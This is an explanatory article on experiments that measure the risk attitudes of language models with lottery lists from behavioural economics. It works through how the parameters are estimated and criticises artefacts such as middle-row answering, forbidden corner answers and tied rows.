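| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Only σ = 0.3 with α = 0.7 fits both lists. The table comes from a pair of inequalities for each list. Someone who switches at row 7 prefers A in row 6 and B in row 7, so the value of A must lie between the values of B in those two rows. In the long-shot list, B's higher payoff is 125 in row 6 and 150 in row 7. With σ = 0.3 and α = 0.7, the values are:

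B in row 6: 5^0.7 + 0.1665 × (125^0.7 − 5^0.7) = 7.46
A: 10^0.7 + 0.3202 × (40^0.7 − 10^0.7) = 7.64
B in row 7: 5^0.7 + 0.1665 × (150^0.7 − 5^0.7) = 8.13

In the likely-win list, the higher payoff is 65 in row 6 and 68 in row 7:

B in row 6: 5^0.7 + 0.6151 × (65^0.7 − 5^0.7) = 12.62
A: 30^0.7 + 0.8131 × (40^0.7 − 30^0.7) = 12.78
B in row 7: 5^0.7 + 0.6151 × (68^0.7 − 5^0.7) = 12.98

Nearby values also satisfy all four inequalities. Liu, in *Time to Change What to Sow* (2013), calculated that this pair of answers puts σ between 0.26 and 0.35 and α between 0.66 and 0.74. The researchers use the midpoint of each range as the estimate.

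The loss list then gives λ. Every outcome in it has a 50% chance, so the probability weights are equal and cancel out. In row 4, option A is a gain of 1 or a loss of 4, and option B is a gain of 30 or a loss of 16. A person with σ = 0 prefers A if 1 − 4λ > 30 − 16λ, so λ must be above 29/12, or 2.42. In row 5, A's loss grows to 8, and the same person prefers B if λ is below 29/8, or 3.63. A switch from A to B at row 5 therefore puts λ between 2.42 and 3.63. Tanaka and colleagues chose the amounts so that σ makes little difference to these limits. With σ = 0.4, the limits are 2.25 and 3.73.

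The average σ was 0.41 in the villages in southern Vietnam and 0.37 in those in the north. The average α was 0.74 in both regions, and the average λ was 2.63. Liu repeated the experiment in 2006 with cotton farmers in four Chinese provinces, as part of a study of why some had been slow to adopt a genetically modified seed. She paid in yuan and halved the numbers in the two lists of gains, which doesn't change the estimates because the factor cancels out.

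### From a record sheet to a prompt

Liu's farmers completed two sentences for each list, one giving the rows where they chose A and the other the rows where they chose B. Jia and colleagues kept this format almost word for word. They showed the model a whole list and said it could choose A from row 1 to some row and B after that. The model had to reply with only the number of the last A row, so an answer of 6 means a switch to B at row 7.

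The models were GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all of which their makers have since replaced. Each model went through the three lists 300 times. Jia and colleagues kept the earlier lists and answers in the prompt during each run and cleared them between runs. For the likely-win list, the prompt therefore included the number the model had just given for the long-shot list, and the model might have repeated it or adjusted it slightly. The farmers could also see their earlier answers, but they had up to an hour and a half of instructions and demonstrations with real balls.

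Asking for one number rules out multiple switching, which is one sign of confusion, but the Vietnamese and Chinese experiments did this too. Jia and colleagues went further and ruled out another sign by forbidding corner answers. The models had to give a number from 1 to 13 for each list of gains and from 1 to 6 for the loss list, so they could not choose A or B throughout. In Liu's sample, 7.6% of farmers chose the same option in all 35 rows. Better-educated farmers did this less often, which suggests that some of those who did it had not understood the task, and Liu checked her results without this group. No row in these lists has an option that is better regardless of risk attitude, unlike row 10 of the Holt–Laury list. A model that replied with random numbers within the limits would therefore produce a believable σ, α and λ every time.

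The ban also prevents models from expressing some risk attitudes. In the first row of the original likely-win list, B already has the higher expected value (39.3 against 39.0), so a risk-neutral person who takes probabilities at face value would choose B in every row, which is a corner answer. Jia and colleagues rounded down most of the half-yuan amounts in Liu's version, which happens to make the expected values in row 1 equal, at 19.5. A risk-neutral model could therefore just about give its true answer by replying 1. A risk-seeking model that took probabilities at face value would choose B in row 1 as well, but the ban ruled out that answer. A risk-seeking model could get a negative σ only if it also overweighted small probabilities.

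The published prompts have only one layout. The safe option is always labelled A and listed first, the rows always run in the same direction, and the lists always come in the same order. A model that favours the letter A, or tends to answer with a certain number, would therefore appear to have an attitude to risk. The middle of the permitted range is 7, and on Tanaka and colleagues' table, answering 7 to both lists of gains gives a σ of about 0.4 and an α of about 0.7, close to the averages for the Vietnamese villagers. A model could therefore produce a human-looking result either by weighing the gambles as people do or by picking a number in the middle.

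The instruction not to explain the answer also matters, because comparing expected values across 14 rows takes a fair amount of arithmetic and these models had to give the number straight away. Newer models that reason before answering might well answer the same prompt differently.

### What the models answered

The table shows each estimate's mean over 300 runs, followed by the standard deviation in brackets and then the lowest and highest values.

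| | σ (curvature) | α (probability weighting) | λ (loss aversion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 (0.16), 0.170 to 0.855 | 1.18 (0.23), 0.445 to 1.320 | 1.48 (0.35), 0.73 to 3.11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.31 (0.02), 0.305 to 0.505 | 0.76 (0.26), 0.555 to 0.810 | 6.32 (2.84), 2.97 to 9.16 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 (0.20), 0.145 to 0.855 | 0.88 (0.26), 0.390 to 1.270 | 2.33 (0.85), 2.02 to 5.02 |
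| Human sample | 0.48 (0.33) | 0.69 (0.23) | 3.47 (3.92) |

Jia and colleagues label the last row "Human Sample". Its six numbers are identical to the averages and standard deviations that Liu reports for the Chinese cotton farmers. Those farmers were about 50 years old on average, had about seven years of schooling, and could win up to 850 yuan, about a month's wages. Averages for other groups differ somewhat. Gemini's λ of 2.33, for example, is well below the Chinese average but close to the Vietnamese average of 2.63.

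All three models came out as risk-averse in every run, since even the lowest σ is above zero. A person with GPT-4 Turbo's average σ would value an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $17, assuming they didn't overweight or underweight the 50% probability. The figure is about $37 for Claude's average, $25 for Gemini's and $26 for the farmers'.

The average estimates of α imply that Claude, Gemini and the farmers overweight small probabilities, while GPT-4 Turbo underweights them. A 10% chance counts as about 15% for Claude, 13% for Gemini and 17% for the farmers, but only 7% for GPT-4 Turbo. Jia and colleagues suggest that a model which underweights unlikely events might write safer and more predictable text. They did not test this, and a model's choices between gambles may not predict how it writes.

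Claude's loss aversion stands out most, but part of it comes from rounding. In the last row of Liu's loss list, the risky option loses 5.5 yuan. Jia and colleagues rounded this down to 5, which is closer to the safe option's loss of 4, and the extreme values in their results confirm that they also used the rounded amounts to calculate λ. At Claude's usual σ, an answer of 6 puts λ between 4.8 and 13.5, with a midpoint of about 9.2. With the original 5.5, the upper limit would be 9.2 and the midpoint about 7.0, so a farmer and Claude could give the same answer but get quite different scores. Judging by the reported mean and standard deviation, about half of Claude's answers must have been 6, the highest number allowed. With Liu's amounts, the same answers would give an average λ of about 5.2, which is still higher than the farmers' 3.47.

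One of the figures for Claude's α must be wrong. The reported values run from 0.555 to 0.810 with a mean of 0.7613. The largest spread compatible with these figures occurs if every value lies at one end of the range or the other, with about 81% of them at the top. The standard deviation would then be

√((0.810 − 0.7613) × (0.7613 − 0.555)) = 0.10

The reported standard deviation is 0.2557, more than twice as large. It may be a typing error, and the mean may well be right, but this standard deviation is not a reliable measure of how much Claude's answers varied.

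### Three hundred runs of one model

Jia and colleagues treat each run as if it were a different person, and they chose 300 runs because that is at the upper end of sample sizes in experiments with people. But the farmers' standard deviation of 0.33 for σ in the table measures how much about 300 people differ from one another, while Claude's 0.02 measures how much its replies changed when the software drew them again from the same scores.

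In some cases, the answers also seem to have varied very little between runs, more like one person answering many times than like different people in a village. Claude's mean σ of 0.3085 is so close to its minimum of 0.305 that nearly all of its runs must have given about the same σ. Gemini's mean λ is also close to its minimum, so most of its runs must have ended with the same answer on the loss list.

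More runs make the average more precise. GPT-4 Turbo's mean σ of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.02 at the usual 95% level, but that margin covers only the randomness in replies to that exact prompt. A thousand more runs of the same prompt would not show how far the average would move if the rows were in reverse order or the safe option were called B.

Later experiments with other models and methods only partly support the general finding of risk aversion. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models tested were risk-averse, to varying degrees. In a betting task described in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), two of five models were more risk-averse than the human participants and the other three were less so.

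### Answering as somebody else

Jia and colleagues also ran the lists with personas. Before each list, they told the model to imagine a person of a certain age, sex, education, marital status and place of residence, and to consider how such a person would make decisions about risk. They first assigned these traits at random. The averages changed a great deal:

| | σ without and with a persona | α without and with a persona | λ without and with a persona |
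|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60, 0.26 | 1.18, 0.85 | 1.48, 1.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.31, 0.34 | 0.76, 0.64 | 6.32, 2.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50, 0.75 | 0.88, 1.22 | 2.33, 2.72 |

GPT-4 Turbo went from the most risk-averse of the three models to the least, and Gemini became the most risk-averse. GPT-4 Turbo also began to overweight small probabilities, while Gemini stopped doing so. Claude's σ barely changed, but its λ fell by more than half. The results were broadly similar when Jia and colleagues matched the traits to real population statistics.

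The particular traits explain little of this. For GPT-4 Turbo, no single trait changed σ by more than 0.04, but adding a persona lowered the average by 0.34. Most of the change must therefore come from the request to imagine somebody. That request also changes the task, because the model now has to predict what another person would choose. The shift shows that the 0.60 depends on how the question is asked, not that GPT-4 Turbo became more willing to take risks.

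The effects of individual traits were mostly small. Jia and colleagues estimated 81 effects for the basic traits, nine for each of the three parameters in each of the three models. Twelve were significant at the 5% level, where chance would produce about four. Nine of the twelve were for Claude. For example, its σ was lower for people with little schooling, and it overweighted small probabilities slightly more for people under 25 and over 55.

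In a further round, Jia and colleagues added sexual orientation, disability, race, religion and political affiliation. They highlight Claude's greater caution when it answered as a member of a sexual minority or as a physically disabled person. For sexual minorities, σ rose by 0.044 to 0.057, which is too large to be easily explained by chance. For physical disability, it rose by only 0.02, which would lower the value of a 50% chance of $100 from about $35 to about $34.

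Some of the other effects that Jia and colleagues mark as significant in this round are not. They mark GPT-4 Turbo's lower loss aversion for supporters of Barack Obama as significant at the 5% level, but the estimate of −0.104 is only 1.7 times its standard error of 0.061, and that level requires about twice the standard error. The effects they mark for supporters of Donald Trump and lifelong Republicans in that model also fall short of this threshold, as does Claude's lower loss aversion for African, Asian and Hispanic personas.

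Jia and colleagues point out that studies of people may find no difference in risk attitudes between sexual minorities and others. They suggest that the human samples may be unrepresentative, or that the models may have absorbed mistaken ideas from their training data. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it includes no people with these traits.

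## What a responder with no risk attitude would score on the same lists

Jia and colleagues' limits on the answers allow 1,014 combinations across the three lists (13 × 13 × 6). Tanaka and colleagues designed the lists so that any combination produces a set of estimates, even if the responder ignores the payoffs.

The scores of a responder with no risk attitude are a useful baseline for the published estimates. The scores below do not appear in Jia and colleagues' paper, but they follow from its payoffs, formulas and rule of taking the midpoint of each range. An "answer" is the number the model is prompted to give, which is the number of the last row in which it takes the safe option, A.

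### The risk-neutral answers

A risk-neutral responder compares expected values. On the long-shot list, A pays 20 with a 30% chance and 5 otherwise, and B pays 2 unless the 10% chance comes up. The balance tips after row 7:

A: 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5
B in row 7: 0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 2 = 9.3
B in row 8: 0.1 × 92 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.0

On the likely-win list, the two options tie at 19.5 in row 1. B rises to 20.2 in row 2 and stays ahead in every later row.

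In row 1 of the loss list, A is worth 5 and B is worth 2.5. In row 2, A's gain drops from 12 to 2, so A is worth 0, while B is still worth 2.5.

The risk-neutral answers are therefore 7, 1 and 1. On the last two lists, 1 is also the lowest answer the prompt allows. Since 12 of the 13 permitted answers to the likely-win list and 5 of the 6 to the loss list are more cautious than the risk-neutral answer, a model that misjudges these gambles can hardly err toward risk.

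The risk-neutral answer on the long-shot list is 7, the exact middle of the permitted range, so the list can't distinguish a model that calculates expected values perfectly from one that always picks the middle row.

### Scoring responders that ignore the payoffs

The table shows the scores of four responders with no risk attitude: one that always names the first permitted row, one that always names a middle row, one that always names the last, and one that picks a permitted row at random for each list. It also includes the risk-neutral responder for comparison.

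| Responder | Answers | σ | α | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 7, 1, 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| First permitted row | 1, 1, 1 | −0.35 | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| Middle row | 7, 7, 3 or 4 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 2.0 or 3.0 |
| Last permitted row | 13, 13, 6 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 10 |
| Random row | any | 0.36 on average | 0.70 on average | 3.6 on average |

The midpoint rule makes the risk-neutral responder score as slightly risk-averse. Its answers fit values of σ from about −0.01 to 0.12, and its true σ of zero is near the bottom of that range.

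The responder that names the first row looks strongly risk-seeking, and the one that names the last row looks extremely risk-averse and loss-averse. The middle-row responder's σ and α are close to people's. Its λ also looks human, since it seems to dislike losses two or three times as much as it likes gains.

The random responder has almost the same average σ and α. Its individual σ scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.26, but few are negative. On Tanaka and colleagues' original payoffs, 154 of the 169 permitted pairs of answers to the two lists of gains give a positive σ, so random answers would produce a risk-averse result about nine times out of ten.

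These averages are close to those of people. With the original payoffs, random answers within Jia and colleagues' limits would average a σ of 0.40, an α of 0.70 and a λ of about 3.1. The Vietnamese villagers averaged 0.37 to 0.41 for σ, 0.74 for α and 2.63 for λ.

This doesn't mean that the villagers answered at random. Tanaka and colleagues found that σ was higher among older and better-educated people, which wouldn't happen if everyone's answers were equally random. But such a pattern can arise if some people answer more randomly than others. *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a large sample of the Danish population.

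On the ten-row Holt–Laury list, a risk-neutral person makes four safe choices, while someone who tosses a coin in every row makes five on average and so looks slightly risk-averse. On a ten-row list where a risk-neutral person would make seven safe choices, the same coin-tosser would look risk-seeking. A group that makes more random choices will therefore seem more risk-averse on the first list and less so on the second. Andersson and colleagues used tasks with different biases of this kind to produce a negative correlation between risk aversion and cognitive ability in one case and a positive correlation in another. In a working-paper version, they also allowed the amount of noise in choices to differ between people, and the relation was no longer significant.

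This matters when a researcher compares a weak language model with a strong one. If the weak model answers more erratically, Jia and colleagues' lists will pull its σ toward 0.36. A risk-neutral strong model would then seem less risk-averse than the weak one, even if they differed only in how reliably they read the table.

### Which rows Claude 3 Opus named

Jia and colleagues report parameters and not the answers behind them, but Claude's σ hardly varied, so its usual answers can be worked out. These are the scores for answers near the middle of the two lists of gains:

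| Answer on the long-shot list | Answer on the likely-win list | σ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

Claude's published averages are 0.3085 and 0.7613, which match an answer of 7 followed by 6. To check that pair, take σ = 0.31 and α = 0.76. The exponent in the value function is then 0.69, and the weights for chances of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% are 0.152, 0.316, 0.633 and 0.835. On the long-shot list:

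B in row 7: 2^0.69 + 0.152 × (75^0.69 − 2^0.69) = 4.36
A: 5^0.69 + 0.316 × (20^0.69 − 5^0.69) = 4.57
B in row 8: 2^0.69 + 0.152 × (92^0.69 − 2^0.69) = 4.81

A is better than B in row 7 and worse in row 8, so the answer is 7. On the likely-win list:

B in row 6: 2^0.69 + 0.633 × (32^0.69 − 2^0.69) = 7.51
A: 15^0.69 + 0.835 × (20^0.69 − 15^0.69) = 7.67
B in row 7: 2^0.69 + 0.633 × (34^0.69 − 2^0.69) = 7.81

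Here the answer is 6. Other nearby values give the same two answers, with σ from about 0.25 to 0.36 and α from about 0.70 to 0.82. The midpoint for σ is 0.305. Claude got this value in nearly every run, so it must nearly always have answered 7 and then 6.

Claude could have arrived at these numbers in at least two ways. It may have weighed the gambles with a moderate dislike of risk, in which case it gave up 3.5 in expected value in row 6 of the likely-win list. Or it may have named a number in the middle of the permitted range and then one next to it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because both predict the same answers on these two lists.

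The loss list gives some evidence against a simple middle-row habit, which would produce 3s and 4s. Claude's lowest λ, 2.97, corresponds to an answer of 4, and its highest, 9.16, to an answer of 6. About half the answers were 6, and the rest seem to have been split fairly evenly between 4 and 5. Strong loss aversion would explain the 6s, but so would repetition, because Claude had just answered 6 to the previous list and that answer was still in the prompt.

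The other two models fit the artificial responders less well. GPT-4 Turbo's average σ and α correspond to answers near 13 on the long-shot list and around 5 on the likely-win list, and its average λ corresponds to about 2 on the loss list. Always naming the first, middle or last row would not produce that combination. Gemini 1.0 Pro mostly answered 3 on the loss list, which is one of the two middle answers, but its average σ of 0.50 is too high for middle answers on both lists of gains. Random answers don't explain it either, since the average σ of 300 random runs would rarely differ from 0.36 by more than 0.03.

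### Moving the middle

Economists have faced the same problem with people. Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) study the pull toward the middle of a list, called the compromise effect, in *Measuring and controlling for the compromise effect when estimating risk preference parameters*. The working-paper version, *Controlling for the Compromise Effect Debiases Estimates of Risk Preference Parameters*, describes an experiment in which 550 people filled in lists with different middle rows. When the researchers ignored the compromise effect, their estimates of risk preferences changed depending on which row was in the middle.

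The same approach would work with a language model. Suppose a researcher removes the first five rows of the long-shot list, so that nine rows remain and the permitted answers run from 1 to 8. A model that compares the gambles as before still prefers A when B's higher payoff is 62 or 75, and B when it is 92. Those are now rows 1, 2 and 3, so its answer falls from 7 to 2. A model that habitually picks a middle row answers 4 or 5, and a model that answered 7 because it tends to produce that number still answers 7.

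Removing rows also changed people's answers in Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre's experiment, so a model that answers 3 instead of 2 hasn't necessarily ignored the payoffs. But the average change in people was less than half a row, while the predictions here are two or more rows apart.

Reversing the rows is most informative on the loss list. With the best version of B first, the model has to name the last row in which it takes B. A model that answered 6 on the original list took B in only one row, so if it is genuinely loss-averse, it should now answer 1. If it answers 6 again, it takes B in six rows, and its λ falls from about 9.2 to 0.9. A model that habitually picks a middle row will still answer 3 or 4.

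Reversing the long-shot list would reveal much less, because an answer of 7 divides its 14 rows evenly. A responder who chooses consistently and one who habitually picks the middle row would both answer 7 again.

Both tests assume that the model's preferences stay much the same between versions. Adding dominated rows, where one option is better whatever happens, avoids this assumption. On the likely-win list, A never pays less than 15. A researcher could add 20 rows at the top in which B's higher payoff rises from 5.00 to 14.50 in steps of 0.50. A's worst outcome is better than B's best in all of these rows, so any chooser that wants more money takes A, whatever its σ and α. Claude's earlier answer of 6 should then become 26. But the middle of the permitted range would be 17, and a model that gives this answer chooses B in row 18, where B pays at most 13.50.

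Here are the three tests together, with the answers that each explanation predicts for a model that originally answered 7, 6 and 6:

| Test | Stable preference | Middle-row habit | Same number as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-shot list without its first five rows | 2 | 4 or 5 | 7 |
| Loss list in reverse order | 1 | 3 or 4 | 6 |
| Likely-win list with 20 dominated rows at the top | 26 | 17 | 6 |

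Random answers would be easy to recognise in the third test. Of its 33 permitted answers, 19 involve choosing B in at least one dominated row, so a random responder would make this mistake in about 58% of runs, while a careful chooser would never make it. A model that always names the first row would also be easy to recognise, because it would choose B in 19 of the 20 dominated rows.

A researcher should also allow corner answers, which are 0 for choosing B in every row and 14 or 7 for choosing A in every row. A model that likes risk could then show it on the likely-win list, and a model that would never accept B on the loss list would no longer have to answer 6. At least some of Claude's 6s might become 7s if they came from very strong loss aversion, but they would stay at 6 if Claude was repeating the previous number. Corner answers would also reveal a habit of naming the lowest permitted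 number, because the answers would move from 1 to 0 on all three lists. A risk-neutral model could answer 0 only on the likely-win list, where the two options in row 1 are tied.

A model may also have both a real preference and a pull toward the middle, and its answers would then fall between the predictions. In their work with people, Beauchamp and colleagues included the pull in the statistical model and estimated it alongside the risk parameters. Their estimates then stayed stable when they changed the middle rows. This method works only if the researcher uses several versions of a list with different middle rows.

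## The whole list at once against one row at a time

Jia and colleagues asked for one number per list, so a model never had to state a decision for each row. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) instead asked nine models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2.1, for a decision on every row. The prompt describes a gamble, gives its expected value and lists seven sure amounts. The model writes "accept" or "reject" next to each amount, where rejecting means playing the gamble, and then gives a reason.

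The gamble in the printed example loses $50 with a 10% chance and $100 with a 90% chance, for an expected loss of $95. The sure losses are $50.00, $52.60, $56.41, $62.01, $70.23, $82.29 and $100.00. A risk-neutral model accepts the first six and rejects the last. A model that would pay up to $98 to avoid the gamble makes the same choices, as does one that would pay no more than $85, because the list has no amounts between $82.29 and $100. With the same seven amounts, a gamble with even odds would have an expected loss of $75, which falls in a gap of about $12 instead of $18.

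Ross and colleagues used 56 gambles involving gains, losses or both, and ran each prompt 100 times at a temperature of 1. They analysed a model only if more than 80% of its replies had a single switching point. Only two of the nine models, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, met this threshold.

These results are now dated. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were both less risk-averse about gains than the people in the benchmark, a 1992 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, although the paper's introduction calls the models and people similar. Neither model distorted the probabilities of gains. With losses, GPT-4 Turbo sought risk, as people tend to, while GPT-4 avoided it.

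Jia and colleagues found GPT-4 Turbo more risk-averse than their human sample, while Ross and colleagues found it less risk-averse than theirs in the same year. The two experiments used different human samples, but they also used different prompts. Ross and colleagues supplied the expected value and asked about each row, and Jia and colleagues did neither.

Ross and colleagues also varied the reply format and the order of the sure amounts, and neither GPT-4 model changed its choices much. The researchers did not split the list into separate prompts. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) made that split with much newer models in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a preprint from the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

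### Eleven sure amounts and six kinds of change

The experiment uses a single gamble, with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing. "Tokens" here are points in a game, not the pieces of text that a model processes. The alternative is a sure amount, which rises from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one over eleven rows. The model receives each row 50 times. According to the prompt, the model is playing a choice game, must choose one option, and should first assess internally which option is better for it.

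A model with a settled attitude to this gamble should give the same answers however the question arrives. Mikaelson and colleagues changed six things to check:

| What changes | Versions |
|---|---|
| Presentation | All eleven amounts in one prompt, or each amount in its own prompt |
| Option order | Sure amount first, or gamble first |
| Reply format | Multiple choice, free text, or JSON (a structured data format) |
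| Reasoning | An explanation before the answer, or the answer alone |
| Wording | For example "5 in 10 times" for 50%, options in a table, or the prompt in legal, archaic or film-noir style |
| Added sentence | For example that it is a Tuesday, that a financial advisor will review the answer, or that most people take the certain amount |

The paper reports 37 rewordings and 31 added sentences, but its appendix describes only 30 rewordings besides the base prompt. The count of 31 includes the version with no added sentence.

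A person with a stable attitude to risk could reasonably respond to some of these changes. Two of the rewordings state that the goal is to maximise tokens, which comes close to an instruction to be risk-neutral. Some of the added sentences say that the tokens convert to computing credits, or that they hardly matter. A shift caused by a rewording or an added sentence therefore isn't always a flaw. It is more clearly a flaw when only the presentation, option order or reply format changes, because the gamble and its meaning stay the same.

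### From 550 answers to one certainty equivalent

With separate presentation, one version of the prompt produces 550 replies. The first step in the analysis is to calculate, for each row, the share of replies that took the sure amount. Here is an invented example of a model that answers somewhat erratically:

| Sure amount | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
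| Sure choices out of 50 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 13 | 25 | 37 | 44 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

Mikaelson and colleagues then rescale the sure amount x so that it runs from 0 to 1, and fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the shares:

u = (x − 5) / 10
P(sure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β0 + β1u))

The computer finds the β0 and β1 that make the observed answers most likely. In the example, they are about −4 and 10. At 10 tokens, u is 0.5, so β0 + β1u = 1 and the curve gives a 73% chance of choosing the sure option, close to the observed 37 out of 50 (74%).

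The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the curve crosses 50%. At that point β0 + β1u equals zero, so u = −β0/β1 = 0.4, which corresponds to 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9 tokens. The gamble has an expected value of 10, so this model is slightly risk-averse. If the crossing falls outside the list, the software moves it to the nearest end, 5 or 15.

To find the margin of error, the software tests other possible crossings. For each one, such as 8.5 tokens, it finds the best-fitting curve through that point and measures how much worse that curve fits the answers. The 95% interval contains all crossings that a standard test does not reject at the 5% level. In the example, it runs from about 8.7 to 9.3 tokens.

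Because the certainty equivalent is estimated as a ratio, it does not depend on how sharply a model chooses. Doubling both β0 and β1 makes the curve steeper without moving the crossing. This is useful because a new format may change only the sharpness. For example, *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how models choose between bookings, found that changes in layout and reasoning altered how decisively six models chose, but in almost every case they still favoured lower prices and better reviews.

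Very decisive models cause a different problem. Suppose a model always gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens or less and always takes 10 or more. A steep enough curve fits these answers perfectly wherever it crosses 50% between 9 and 10. To get a single figure, the software adds a small penalty for extreme coefficients, which places the crossing near the middle, at 9.5. In a companion experiment with the same gamble, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate was 9.5, with an interval from 9.02 to 9.98. Claude Opus 5's was 9.10, with a much narrower interval from 8.96 to 9.20. Opus 5's crossing is easier to locate because its answers varied within rows, and the rise in the share of sure choices from row to row shows roughly where it is indifferent.

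*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by putting some parameter estimates, including loss aversion, in brackets and not interpreting them if the fitted formula predicts at least 98% of a model's choices. In that case, almost any value of those parameters would fit.

Mikaelson and colleagues are less careful when they write that GPT-5.6 came within 0.01 tokens of risk neutrality. The model's answers show only that its certainty equivalent lies between 9 and 10 tokens. Adding rows at 9.25, 9.50 and 9.75 would narrow that range, but more draws from the same rows would not.

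### The row where neither option is better

The phrase "within 0.01 tokens" also takes 9.5 as the neutral point, although the gamble is worth 10. This comes from the row that offers a sure 10 tokens. Its two options have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral model has no reason to prefer either one, but it still has to answer. Its habit in that row decides its score:

| Answer in the 10-token row | Estimated certainty equivalent | Corresponding σ |
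|---|---|---|
| Always the sure amount | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| Sure amount and gamble equally often | 10.0 | 0 |
| Always the gamble | 10.5 | −0.08 |

All three models make the same choices in the other ten rows, and none gives up any expected value. Yet one appears slightly risk-averse and another slightly risk-seeking, with a difference of one token between them. A habit of answering A would be enough to cause this if the researcher did not vary the order of the options.

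The companion experiment contains a likely example. Llama 4 Maverick scored 10.44 when it chose for itself and 9.58 when it chose for a person. The difference is statistically clear, and Mikaelson and colleagues interpret it as greater caution for people. But a model that usually gambled in the tied row for itself, and usually took the sure amount for a person, would produce about the same two scores. That would still be a difference in behaviour, but it would not change the average payoff.

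The choice of neutral point can mislead. Mikaelson and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 mini as risk-seeking because its average certainty equivalent, 10.02, is above their neutral point of 9.49. But a risk-neutral model that treated the tie as a coin toss would have scored 10.

Elsewhere they sensibly classify a result as risk-averse or risk-seeking only if its whole interval is more than half a row away from neutrality, a condition that a score of 9.5 doesn't meet. They don't take the same care with a set of plain money gambles, where they call five models "mildly risk averse". Two of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, come from different companies but have identical scores in all four cases the paper lists (0.479, 0.475, 0.479 and 0.475, where 0.5 is neutral). The spacing of the rows is a more plausible explanation for this agreement than shared risk aversion.

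Lists for people contain ties too. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025) gives people 29 rows, each comparing a 50% chance of €30 with a sure amount that starts at €1 and rises by €1 per row. The tie comes in row 15, where both options have an expected value of €15. Since people only name the row where they want to switch, a risk-neutral person can equally well answer 15 or 16.

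Researchers also differ in how they score the same answers. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, uses the lowest sure amount a person accepts as the certainty equivalent. By that rule, someone who takes the sure 10 tokens scores 10 and appears exactly risk-neutral, while someone who gambles in that row scores 11. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), which like Ross and colleagues uses 56 gambles and 100 draws of each, uses the point where the model expresses indifference as the certainty equivalent. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* needs a rule for ties so it can count how many choices a formula predicts correctly. It treats a formula that gives both options a 50% chance as predicting the gamble, so the risk-neutral formula gets credit in tied rows only when the model gambles. Certainty equivalents from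 two papers can therefore differ by half a row or more even when the models behave identically.

A list without a tie is easy to design. If the gamble paid 21 tokens instead of 20, its expected value would be 10.5. A risk-neutral model would choose the gamble over a sure 10 tokens but prefer a sure 11 to the gamble, so its estimate would be 10.5, which is exactly neutral.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6

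Mikaelson and colleagues ran the experiment on fifteen OpenAI models from five generations: GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. Each generation had a full-size model and smaller versions called mini and nano. These models answered without a separate reasoning phase, although half the prompts asked them to explain their thinking before they chose. This part of the experiment varied presentation, option order, reply format and reasoning, and left out the rewordings and added sentences.

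Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The curvature parameter σ fell from about 0.29 to 0.10 and then 0.07, which is the value for a risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount in the tied row. The smaller models' averages did not rise steadily. The nano versions fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 by GPT-5.4, while the mini versions rose from 7.23 to 10.02 with GPT-4.1 mini. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of 9.5.

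Answers also became steadier. Mikaelson and colleagues measure this in two ways. The first is the spread between repeated draws of the same prompt. To estimate it, they simulate 50 new answers per row from the observed shares, refit the curve, and repeat this 2,000 times. They then multiply the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of draws, so that it describes a single pass through the list instead of an average. The second is the largest difference in certainty equivalent between versions of the prompt, such as the two option orders.

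Both numbers fell from generation to generation, with a few exceptions, mostly at GPT-5.4. Within each generation, the larger models had lower numbers than the smaller ones. The paper calls these measures "stability", but a larger number means a less stable model, so when it reports that stability decreases across generations, the answers are becoming more stable.

The older models were closer to risk-neutral when all eleven amounts were in one prompt, and more risk-averse when each amount had its own prompt. Models that explained their reasoning before answering were also closer to risk-neutral than models that only answered. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute both effects to calculation, arguing that a full list and room to reason make expected values easier to compare.

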